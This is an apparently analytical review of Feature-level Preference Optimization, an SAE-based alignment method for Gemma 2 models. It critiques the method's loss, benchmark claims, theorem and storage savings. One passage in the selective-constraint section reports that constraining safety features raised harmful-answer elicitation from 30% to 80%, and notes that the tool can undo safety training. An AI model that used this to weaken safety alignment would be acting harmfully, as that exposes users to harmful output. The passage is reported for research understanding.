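Yin and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the chosen response in the example has drifted less, with $D(y_w) = 1$, the constraint is $0.05 \times (4.125 - 1) \approx 0.156$, and $v = 0.03 - 0.156 = -0.126$. The loss is 0.758, compared with 0.678 without the constraint and 0.693 at the start of training. The policy ranks the pair better than the reference model did, but its loss has gone up because the features of the rejected response have moved too far compared with those of the chosen response.

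FPO and DPO both set $\beta$ to 0.1, but DPO multiplies it by a sum over all tokens, while FPO uses an average. If both responses have 200 tokens and the policy has gained 0.3 per token on the reference model, $v$ is 6 in DPO and, leaving out the constraint, 0.03 in FPO. SimPO also uses averages, so it needs a much larger $\beta$, which Yin and colleagues set to 2.

This changes how much each pair contributes to training. A pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-v)$. For DPO in this example that is 0.002, so a pair that the policy has already learned has almost no effect. For FPO it is 0.49, almost the same as for a pair on which the policy has made no progress. With $\beta = 0.1$, FPO therefore comes close to weighting all pairs equally, apart from the effect of the constraint. Rafailov and colleagues found that a loss without DPO's weighting led to meaningless repetition. Yin and colleagues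 report no such collapse, perhaps because they trained for one pass over the data with a very low learning rate.

### Only the rejected response is on the leash

The gradient of the loss shows what the constraint actually does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-v)\,\big(\beta\,\nabla_\theta[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \alpha\beta\,\nabla_\theta D(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The margin does not appear in the gradient because it is a constant. The feature difference on the chosen response does not appear either, because the stop-gradient operator treats it as a constant. Training therefore pushes the policy to widen the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities and to bring the features on the rejected response, but not those on the chosen response, back towards the reference model.

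$D(y_w)$ still affects the size of the update through $v$. When the features on the chosen response have drifted a lot, $v$ is larger and the whole update for that pair is smaller. Drift on the rejected response has the opposite effect. In the example, the constraint raises the pair's weight from 0.49 to 0.53, which strengthens both the preference term and the restraint.

FPO inherits this asymmetry from the second loss of Zeng and colleagues. Both give almost no penalty to a policy that changes greatly on good responses and little on bad ones.

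Another limit, which TDPO does not share, is that the constraint can't directly turn a feature back on once the policy has switched it off. An SAE's encoder outputs exactly zero when a feature is below its threshold, and a small change in the activation leaves it at zero. If the policy had switched feature B off on every token, the squared difference would be 9 and the loss would be higher, but B would contribute nothing to the gradient. The constraint can still weaken a feature that has newly appeared, like C.

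### Loose ends in the definition

A developer implementing FPO from the paper has to settle several details, including how to pool the feature codes. The text describes the pooling as an average, but the formula adds up the codes without dividing by the number of tokens. If a feature shifts by 0.01 on each of 200 tokens, the average shifts by 0.01 and the sum by 2, so the squared penalty is 40,000 times as large with the sum. Summing would also constrain long responses much more strictly than short ones, even though the log-probability term no longer depends on length.

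The formula divides by $k$, although the union can contain up to $2k$ features. In the example, this gives 4.125, while the true average over the three features is 2.75. Dividing by $k$ makes the penalty larger whenever the two lists disagree. That may be harmless or even useful, but $D$ is then not the mean squared error that Yin and colleagues call it. The formula also selects the strongest features from the codes of single tokens but compares pooled values, so it is unclear whether there is one list per response or one per position. The hyperparameter table gives the SAE's width as 16k but no value for $k$.

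The most serious gap is in storage. To avoid loading the reference model during training, Yin and colleagues save only $k$ feature values for each response. In the example, the saved list is A = 4 and B = 3. The policy's list also includes C, which has no saved reference value. Treating the missing value as zero gives the right answer here. But if C had been the reference model's third-strongest feature, with a value of 1.5, the true squared difference would be 0.25, while the program would compute 4 and penalise the policy for a change that mostly had not happened. Saving every feature that is active anywhere in the response would fix this but make the lists longer.

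The paper also describes the encoder as a ReLU, but it uses Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU models. Running them with a plain ReLU would keep many weak activations that they were trained to discard.

### Win rates against the older methods

Yin and colleagues tested FPO on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They first taught each model to hold a conversation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training it to imitate the responses in 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. They then trained separate copies of each SFT model with each method, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. All methods used a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

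The comparison used three benchmarks of open-ended questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500. For both, the result is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred FPO's response. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also includes a length-controlled (LC) win rate that corrects for this. A value of 50 means a tie.

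| FPO against | 2B: AlpacaEval, LC | 2B: AlpacaEval | 2B: Arena-Hard | 9B: AlpacaEval, LC | 9B: AlpacaEval | 9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| TDPO-1 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 51.0 |

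On the third benchmark, MT-Bench, the judge scores answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. FPO's average was 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than the other methods' with the 2B model and 0 to 0.3 points higher with the 9B model.

Most of these margins are too small to distinguish from chance. For two equally good models, the standard error of a win rate is $\sqrt{0.25/805}$, or about 1.8 percentage points, on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, and about 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500. A margin usually needs to reach two standard errors to count as evidence of a difference, which is roughly 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.5 on Arena-Hard. Only four of the 30 win rates reach these thresholds. All four are for the 2B model, and two are against SFT, which has had no preference training.

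The other two are the plain AlpacaEval win rates against TDPO-1 and TDPO-2. Correcting for length lowers them to 51.5 and 50.9, which suggests the judge preferred FPO partly because it wrote longer responses. These error estimates also cover only the choice of questions, and retraining the model with a different random seed would add variation.

The abstract claims a win-rate improvement of more than 5 percentage points over state-of-the-art baselines. The text gives the largest gain as 5.08 points, which matches only one entry in the table, the 55.1% win rate against SFT. The largest lead over another preference method is 4.4 points.

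At 9B, FPO and TDPO-2 score almost the same on every benchmark. Yin and colleagues suggest that an SAE of the same width decomposes a small model more fully than a large one and so gives more accurate constraints. They didn't test this with a wider SAE on the 9B model, although Gemma Scope includes some. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the table, is that the methods may hardly differ at either size. Even SFT, which involves no preference training, loses to FPO by only 2.4 points on AlpacaEval at 9B, which leaves little room for one form of preference training to beat another.

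A tie with TDPO-2 would still be a good result for FPO, which is meant to be a substitute that uses fewer resources, and Yin and colleagues measured about 17% lower memory use. But the value of that saving depends on whether TDPO's constraint is useful. *TGDPO* (2025), a paper on a different token-level method, included TDPO as a baseline on the same three benchmarks and reports that TDPO's performance was very close to DPO's. FPO's lead over DPO never exceeds 1.7 points, and DPO doesn't need an SAE.

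### Accuracy, variety and a KL penalty for SimPO

Win rates are a poor measure of whether the policy has kept its range of expression, which was the main reason for TDPO's constraint, so Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy and entropy. Accuracy is the share of UltraFeedback pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so a higher value means more varied text.

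In response to reviewers, they also added a SimPO model with a KL penalty. This is an important comparison, because it keeps SimPO's length normalisation and uses the ordinary kind of constraint. The results for Gemma 2 2B are:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy | AlpacaEval win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 1.66 | – | – |
| TDPO-1 | 63.2% | 1.65 | – | – |
| SimPO | 63.4% | 1.64 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
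| SimPO + KL | 63.6% | 1.66 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| TDPO-2 | 64.2% | 1.68 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FPO | 64.1% | 1.68 | 51.8 | 50.2 |

FPO matches TDPO-2 on both accuracy and entropy, as a good substitute should. However, the entropies all fall within a narrow range. If the values use natural logarithms, 1.64 corresponds to a choice between 5.2 equally likely options and 1.68 to a choice between 5.4.

SimPO with a KL penalty scores one point lower than FPO on the plain win rate and 0.4 points higher on the length-controlled one. The evidence therefore doesn't show that constraining features gives better quality than constraining KL divergence, so any case for FPO has to rest on computational efficiency.

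These win rates appear to be measured against TDPO-2, since its own entries are exactly 50. If so, FPO beats TDPO-2 by 1.8 points here and by 4.0 in the main table, for the same model and benchmark. This discrepancy is another reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

Neither comparison includes a model with FPO's stored margin and no feature constraint. FPO differs from SimPO in both the margin and the constraint, and from TDPO-2 in length normalisation as well as the type of constraint. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would show how much the features contribute.

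Yin and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. They tested five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on the first 100 Arena-Hard questions, and FPO beat the other methods at three or four of the five. This result adds little evidence because the standard error with 100 questions is 5 points. If two models were equally good, each would also have a 50% chance of winning at three or more of the five temperatures.

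### Which layer to constrain, and how strongly

The SAE can be applied to any layer of the policy, and the choice of layer determines which parameters the penalty constrains. A penalty on features at layer 12 sends gradients only to that layer and the ones before it, so later layers can change freely, even in ways that greatly alter the output. Yin and colleagues compared early, middle and late layers of Gemma 2 2B and found that late ones worked best. They chose layer 25, the last one, and an SAE for the residual stream. They also tested SAEs for the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

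A larger $\alpha$ kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced its accuracy, and 0.5 gave the best balance. The stop-gradient operator also helped, as it had for TDPO.

Adding more layers made the results worse. With layer 25 alone, accuracy was 64.1% and the AlpacaEval win rate was 51.8. Adding layer 0 reduced them to 62.1% and 47.2, and adding layer 12 reduced them to 61.9% and 48.4. Accuracy fell to 58.2% with layers 24 and 25, and to 51.4% with layers 0, 12 and 25. Yin and colleagues conclude that a single layer gives more stable alignment. The results may instead be worse because each extra layer adds its own penalty, which tightens the total constraint unless $\alpha$ is reduced. A tighter constraint lowers accuracy even with one layer.

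The three-layer model's accuracy is almost 13 points below that of the single-layer model, yet its length-controlled win rate is nearly the same, at 49.8 compared with 50.2. Either accuracy on the training pairs is a very weak indicator of response quality, or the win rates are not sensitive enough to detect a large change in the model. Both possibilities weaken the case for using these measures to choose settings.

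### Constraining only chosen features

A KL penalty restrains every aspect of the policy's output at once, whereas a feature constraint has a separate term for each feature, so it could in principle restrain one behaviour and leave the rest free to change. Developers may find this selectivity more interesting than a more efficient version of TDPO.

Yin and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B with four kinds of behaviour. To find the relevant features, they picked the 50 that responded most strongly to individual tokens of the target kind, then checked the features' average values across whole datasets. They gave each feature a switch, also called $\beta$, that applies the constraint to the feature when set to 1 and removes it when set to 0. The learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 40 times the rate in the main experiment.

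| Constrained features | What they measured | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features for text formats | Correct JSON (a data format) on request | 46% | 3% |
| JSON feature only | Correct JSON on request | 46% | 4% |
| French | Responses in French | 80% | 3% |
| Safety-related | Successful attempts to elicit harmful answers | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful content | Successful attempts to elicit harmful answers | 30% | 5% |
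| Positive sentiment | Outputs with positive sentiment | 65% | 5% |
| Negative sentiment | Outputs with positive sentiment | 65% | 93% |

Constraining the safety features made the model less safe, because the constraint stops training from strengthening them. To make a model safer, a developer has to constrain the features for harmful content and leave the safety features free. The same tool can therefore undo safety training, and misidentifying what a feature represents could have serious effects.

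The effects are very large, much larger than any in the benchmark results, and the loss function doesn't readily explain them. The constraint penalizes the squared difference between the policy's feature and the reference model's, so on its own it can hold a feature at its old level but can't push it lower. If it worked this way, the 3% for JSON would mean that the SFT model hardly ever produced correct JSON and that preference training without the constraint taught it to do so. If the SFT model already managed 40%, the constraint must have removed an ability it already had. Yin and colleagues give no SFT scores for this experiment, so it's unclear which happened.

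The sentiment results make it less likely that the constraint simply preserves features. With the positive features constrained, 5% of outputs were positive and 95% negative. With the negative features constrained, 93% were positive and 7% negative. If each constraint had only preserved the starting rate, the starting model would have produced 5% positive and 7% negative outputs, which is impossible if every output counts as one or the other. Preservation could still contribute if training strengthened the unconstrained features until they crowded out the others. Or the switch may suppress features directly, in which case the experiment tests something other than the published loss.

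The French result raises a similar problem. The loss restrains features only on rejected responses in the training data. A French feature is inactive on English text in both models, so its squared difference there is zero. To reduce French output from 80% to 3%, the training pairs would have to contain a good deal of French, but the description of the experiment lists only the evaluation datasets.

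It is also unclear how precise the control was. In their summary for a general audience, Yin and colleagues write that FPO can adjust specific behaviours without harming overall performance. When they constrained only the JSON feature, the model still followed 73% of instructions to capitalise text and 55% of instructions to highlight it. When they constrained the French features, the model responded in German to 45% of the German test and in Italian to 50% of the Italian test. Without the corresponding rates for an unconstrained model, we can't tell how much these other abilities suffered. The experiment also lacks a general benchmark such as AlpacaEval, the obvious check on overall performance.

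### Follow-up work

No other group appears to have repeated FPO's experiments. Later papers on preference training have mostly used SAE features as something to change rather than as a measure of drift. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains an adapter, a small added network, to steer a model's SAE features. It shares much of FPO's set-up, with SimPO as the loss and UltraFeedback as the data, but it uses SimPO specifically because that method needs no reference model.

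In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged. They use preference data to work out which features to adjust for each kind of prompt, then adjust those features while the model generates text, only on tokens where the features are already active. This improved MT-Bench scores and was competitive on AlpacaEval for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the two models Yin and colleagues used, and for Qwen3-8B.

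Zhao and colleagues cite FPO among earlier uses of SAEs in alignment, but their reinforcement learning method keeps the usual KL penalty and uses features only to decide which tokens get credit. This is weak evidence against FPO, because replacing the KL penalty gains less in reinforcement learning, where it takes less compute than TDPO's and the reference values can't be computed offline.

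## Does a small feature difference guarantee a small change in outputs?

FPO penalises a difference in features in order to keep the policy's next-token probabilities close to the reference model's. Yin and colleagues connect the two with a theorem in an appendix. The theorem is nearly right for an idealised penalty, and can be made stronger, but it doesn't cover the penalty that FPO computes.

### From features to KL divergence

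The theorem concerns a single position of a response. Let $h$ be the last layer's activation there, $c$ its SAE code and $z$ the logits, and let $\Delta$ stand for the policy's value minus the reference model's. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ has one row per vocabulary entry, so $z = W_{\text{out}}h$. Yin and colleagues assume three things:

- The SAE reconstructs both models' activations to within a small distance $\epsilon$.
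- The matrix $K = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{dec}}$, which turns a difference in codes into a difference in logits, lengthens no vector by more than a factor $M$.
- The logits change so little that a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence is accurate.

If the reconstructions are accurate, the two models' activations differ by about $W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta c$, because the decoder's constant offset is the same for both and cancels. Multiplying by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives $\Delta z \approx K\,\Delta c$, so the logit difference is at most $M$ times as long as the feature difference.

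The last step goes from logits to probabilities. When $\Delta z$ is zero, the KL divergence is zero and at its minimum, so for small changes it grows with the square of $\Delta z$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta z^\top H\,\Delta z, \qquad H = \text{diag}(p_{\text{ref}}) - p_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{ref}}^\top$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes in each direction. Yin and colleagues take its largest possible value to be 1 and obtain

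$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \tfrac{M^2}{2}\|\Delta c\|^2$$

The paper justifies the small-change assumption by noting that the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and learns slowly, but its own experiment on selected features used a much higher learning rate.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that a smaller feature difference lowers an upper bound on the KL divergence, and the divergence itself can still rise. For example, if the divergence is 0.1 and the bound is 10, the bound can drop to 5 while the divergence doubles to 0.2.

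### The bound holds for changes of any size

The small-change assumption turns out to be unnecessary. Let $A(z) = \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which mathematicians call the log-partition function. Its slope at $z$ is the vector of probabilities. Inserting the softmax formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = A(z_\theta) - A(z_{\text{ref}}) - \sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\Delta z_v$$

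This equation is exact. The right-hand side is the height of $A$ above its tangent plane at the reference model's logits. If the curvature of $A$ never exceeds $L$, that height is at most $\frac{L}{2}\|\Delta z\|^2$, however far apart the two sets of logits are. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument with $L = 1$ to prove that $D_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{1}{2}\|\Delta z\|^2$ for any $\Delta z$.

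The true maximum is $L = \frac{1}{2}$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contains a short proof based on a variance. For any probabilities $p$,

$$\Delta z^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\Delta z = \sum_v p(v)\,\Delta z_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p(v)\,\Delta z_v\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of $\Delta z_v$ when we draw the token $v$ at random from $p$. Let $R$ be the gap between the largest and the smallest entry of $\Delta z$. A quantity that varies over a range of width $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$, which it reaches when half the probability sits at each end. Since $(a-b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, we also have $R^2 \le 2\|\Delta z\|^2$. Together these give

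$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \tfrac{1}{8}R^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta z\|^2$$

With perfect reconstructions, the KL divergence is therefore at most $\frac{M^2}{4}\|\Delta c\|^2$, half the bound in FPO's appendix. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for softmax is $\frac{1}{2}$, where many earlier papers assumed 1. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and one logit rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, the KL divergence is 0.43, the corrected bound is 0.5 and the original bound is 1. As the logit changes shrink, the ratio of the divergence to the corrected bound approaches 1.

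With a large vocabulary, a bound based on $\|\Delta z\|^2$ can still be very loose. For example, adding 0.01 to every logit changes no probabilities, but with 256,000 tokens, $\frac{1}{4}\|\Delta z\|^2$ is 6.4. The bound with $R$ correctly gives zero.

### What the SAE fails to rebuild

The theorem assumes a small reconstruction error $\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ does not appear in its final inequality. Write $e = h - \hat{h}$ for the error. The activations then differ by exactly $W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta c + \Delta e$, and the corrected bound becomes

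$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \tfrac{1}{4}\big(M\,\|\Delta c\| + \|W_{\text{out}}\,\Delta e\|\big)^2$$

If the two models have identical features, the first term is zero but the second may not be.

The five-feature SAE that we worked through by hand shows how this can happen. It kept only the two strongest features, so it represented the activation $2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3$ by its first two terms. Suppose this is the reference model's activation, and training moves the policy's activation to $2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 - 0.9\,d_3$. The two strongest features and their values stay the same, so the feature difference is zero.

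Suppose the model's vocabulary has only two words, "yes" and "no". The logit for "yes" is twice the activation's component along $d_3$, and the logit for "no" is always 0. In the reference model, "yes" has a logit of 1.0 and a probability of 73%. In the policy, it has a logit of $-1.8$ and a probability of 14%. The KL divergence is 0.89, but FPO's constraint does not measure any of this difference.

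Real cases should be milder, because only the difference between the policy's error and the reference model's error matters. The two errors are the same at the start of training, so they cancel completely. The bound needs a limit on how far they diverge during training, and FPO doesn't measure that divergence.

### Top features and the final normalisation

Yin and colleagues' proof ends with a sum over the "top $m$" features, but $m$ is also their symbol for the SAE's full width, so the sum covers every feature. FPO's loss keeps only the top $k$ features of each model. Every omitted term is zero or positive, so the partial sum can be smaller than the full one and is no longer guaranteed to limit the KL divergence. For example, if the kept features contribute 1 to the squared difference and 1,000 omitted features have each shifted by 0.1, the omitted features add 10, and the full sum is 11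 times as large as the one FPO computes.

Keeping only the $k$ strongest features may be a minor problem for a single token. Yin and colleagues plot feature values for Gemma 2 2B and find that fewer than 50 of about 16,000 are significant. If $k$ is at least the number of active features in each model, the list includes all of them. Over a whole response, though, different tokens activate different features, so the pooled code can have far more non-zero entries than any single token's code. Selecting features by strength can also leave out a weak feature that has a large effect on the logits.

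The formula $z = W_{\text{out}}h$ also leaves out a step. Before multiplying by the output matrix, Gemma 2 rescales the activation to a standard length:

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. (The model then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which we can treat as part of $W_{\text{out}}$.) This step enlarges differences between short activations. With two entries, the activations $(0.1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 0.1)$ become $(1.4,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1.4)$, exactly the same result as for $(10,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 10)$. The squared difference before rescaling is 0.02 for the first pair and 200 for the second, yet both pairs produce the same change in output.

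A correct theorem would require both activations to have length at least $r$ and would include an extra factor of $\sqrt{n}/r$ in its bound on the logits. Gemma 2 also limits the size of its logits with a smooth cap, but the cap can only shrink differences, so the bound still holds.

The theorem bounds the change in outputs only when FPO constrains the last layer. If FPO constrains an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the activation further, and the bound no longer applies.

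### Changes of order that pooling hides

Pooling discards the position of each feature, so $D$ is zero when a feature has the values $(1, 0)$ at two positions in the reference model and $(0, 1)$ at the same positions in the policy.

The output can still change a great deal. Let "yes" have the logit $4c - 2$, where $c$ is the feature's value, and let "no" have the logit 0. The feature then raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 88%:

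| | Reference: feature | Reference: P("yes") | Policy: feature | Policy: P("yes") | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.52 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.881 | 1.52 |

The sequential KL divergence is 3.05. Suppose the stored response is "yes no". The reference model gives it a probability of $0.881 \times 0.881$, or 78%, and the policy gives it $0.119 \times 0.119$, or 1.4%. If this is the rejected response, FPO's preference term rewards the drop from 78% to 1.4%, and the constraint that should limit the drop contributes nothing.

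The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so pooling before squaring tends to underestimate the drift at individual positions and can't guarantee an upper bound. Comparing the features at each position and then summing the squared differences would avoid this. In the example, that sum would be 2, and with $M = 4$ the corrected bound would be 8, above the true value of 3.05.

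### Different features, nearly the same output

Features can also differ greatly while the output hardly changes. For example, if the policy's activation going into the final normalisation is exactly twice the reference model's, both have the same direction, so the rescaled activations and the output probabilities are identical. But in an SAE without offsets or thresholds, every feature value doubles, and a feature that goes from 4 to 8 adds 16 to the squared difference.

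The JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope, which Yin and colleagues used, can also exaggerate small changes. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and its value before thresholding rises from 1.99 to 2.01. Its entry in the code jumps from 0 to 2.01, which adds about 4 to the squared difference. The activation has barely moved, so the reconstruction error changes to offset nearly all of the jump.

Unlikely tokens are another cause. The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so even a large relative change in a rare token counts for little. If the probability of one token in a two-token vocabulary falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its log-probability drops by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. Nielsen and colleagues prove a bound in this direction for models that give every token a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below one third:

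$$\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \frac{4\,(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

They first shift each model's logits to average zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 256,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1 in 256,000, so the KL divergence is multiplied by at least 160 million. They conclude that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

Without such a minimum probability, there is no bound. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence was arbitrarily close to zero but whose final activations were far from being linear transformations of each other. They lengthened the output vectors until both models were almost certain of the same token, and arranged the remaining tokens differently in each model. FPO's policy is unlikely to drift so far from the reference model.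 Still, a low KL divergence does not imply that the features are unchanged, and FPO may penalise changes that a reader could not notice in the output.

### Do the two measures move together?

As implemented, FPO's constraint is a heuristic. It may well correlate with KL divergence, since changes in strong features usually change the logits, but no theorem guarantees that a small feature difference means a small divergence. Experiments are needed to determine how well it substitutes for KL divergence.

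Yin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with each method, took 32 sets of responses, and measured how far each policy had drifted from the reference model on the chosen and the rejected response. They computed the gap between the two drifts once with the sequential KL divergence and once with FPO's feature difference. They report that the two gaps agree closely and take this as support for their approach.

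The evidence is thin. The results are plotted without a correlation coefficient, and 32 sets is a small sample. Two gaps can also match when the underlying drifts differ. For example, drifts of 1 and 2 have the same gap as drifts of 11 and 12. Both gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which response drifted further. The published definition of the feature gap also multiplies the chosen response's drift by $\beta$ but not the rejected one's. If that isn't a misprint, the feature gap with $\beta = 0.1$ mostly reflects the rejected response's drift.

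The two measures also have a common cause, since a method that changes the model more will tend to increase both, whether or not the feature difference identifies which responses have drifted. A more informative test would compute both measures for each of many responses from one trained policy and check whether they rank the responses in the same order.

### How much a reconstruction changes the output

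Researchers have measured the effect of the reconstruction error on outputs much more thoroughly, though not in alignment training. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and record the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means the model typically gives that token about 90% of the probability it did before.

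Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, a different group from FPO's, measured the rise for published SAEs. They then replaced each SAE's fixed activation function with a learned ratio of two polynomials and trained the SAE further at about the same L0:

| Language model and layer | SAE type | Width | L0 | Rise in loss | Rise after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
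| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | ReLU | 24,576 | 51 | 0.142 | 0.101 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | TopK | 32,768 | 32 | 0.114 | 0.096 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | ReLU | 4,096 | 122 | 0.404 | 0.187 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | JumpReLU | 4,096 | 155 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | TopK | 4,096 | 160 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | ReLU | 65,536 | 1,272 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 16,384 | 712 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
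| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | TopK | 4,096 | 640 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The low figures for Gemma come from codes with hundreds of active features per token, which is not very compact. With 32 to 160 active features, the smaller models' losses rise by at least 0.11. The new activation function helps ReLU SAEs most. It does not change the loss for the JumpReLU SAEs in the table, which are the type FPO uses. None of these measurements is for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where FPO applies its constraint and any error directly affects the logits.

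Some papers instead report the share of the loss "recovered" compared with setting the activations to zero. This makes the error look negligible because zeroing a layer does so much damage. The TopK SAE for GPT-2 small recovers 98.9%, but the remaining 1.1% is still a rise of 0.114 in the loss. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new way to train SAEs and reports better recovery at the same L0 on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

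Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions can change its output distribution even when the loss barely rises. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu et al., 2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing for each token the layer that most affected the prediction. Using this SAE's reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE with the same 64 active features raised it by 0.10. Yet the KL divergence from the original model was 495 for the new SAE and 109 for the ordinary one (presumably totals over many tokens). The new SAE's reconstructions made the model better at predicting text by changing its behavior. A constraint meant to keep a policy close to its reference model needs a low KL divergence, so the ordinary SAE would be the better choice for it.

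### Training the SAE on outputs

Most SAEs learn to minimise squared reconstruction error, which counts errors in every direction equally, even if the model's output depends strongly on some directions and hardly at all on others. The loss for an end-to-end SAE also includes the KL divergence between the language model's output with its own activations and its output with the reconstructions. This takes much more computation, because the language model has to process each text twice during training.

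Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage is usually enough. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big)$$

For each batch, he set $\alpha$ to the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, so that both terms had equal weight. This reduced the rise in loss by 20–50%, so a rise of 0.10 would fall to between 0.05 and 0.08. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, the short stage matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features and took about half the time. At 20 active features it did worse.

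Much of the damage seems to have a simple cause. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement from a tiny correction to the SAE's matrices, and combining several correction methods added little. Zeng, Fu and colleagues also tried KL training, adjusting only the decoder of their SAE. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the loss rose by 0.07 instead of falling by 0.20.

For FPO, an SAE tuned this way could shrink the missing term $\|W_{\text{out}}\,\Delta e\|$, because its reconstruction error would lie mostly in directions that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps close to zero. The Gemma Scope SAEs had no such training. Better reconstructions would not fix the problems with pooling and top-$k$ selection.

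Training an SAE to preserve the model's outputs may also make its features worse. In Karvonen's tests, SEAs trained end-to-end throughout predicted text about as well as the others but scored noticeably lower on several measures of feature quality, including absorption. Using end-to-end training only in a short final stage had mixed effects. ReLU SAEs got better at isolating single concepts but worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier, while TopK SAEs changed less and less consistently. When he dropped the squared error and trained on KL divergence alone, the output was equally good but the reconstructions were much worse, so an SAE can preserve a model's predictions without representing its activations accurately.

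## How much memory, storage and computation do features save?

FPO shows no clear gain in quality, so the case for it depends largely on how much training memory, disk space for stored reference results, and computation it needs.

### The size of the tables

Yin and colleagues start from the table of probabilities that a model produces for one sequence. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 positions gives

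$$256{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \approx 262 \text{ million numbers}$$

The paper gives the vocabulary size as 265K, but its total of 262 million matches 256,000. The table takes 0.52 GB at 2 bytes per number and 1.05 GB at 4 bytes. TDPO needs four such tables per preference pair, so a pair of this length takes 2.1 to 4.2 GB, not counting working copies.

With 50 active features per token, the SAE codes for the same sequence contain 51,200 features. If each feature's index and value take 2 bytes each, the codes take 0.2 MB, about 1/2,600 of the size of one table. The memory saving is smaller during training, because the encoder has to compute all 16,384 values at each position before it can discard the weak ones. Across the sequence, those values take 34 MB, about a sixteenth of the size of the table.

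The table matters most for small models with large vocabularies. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the matrix that connects activations to the vocabulary has 590 million parameters in the 2B model, or 23% of the total, and 1.18 billion in the 27B model, or 4%. The table for a given text is the same size for both models, but everything else in the larger one takes far more memory. Newer Gemma models have kept the large vocabulary. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists about 262,000 entries for Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 4 E4B.

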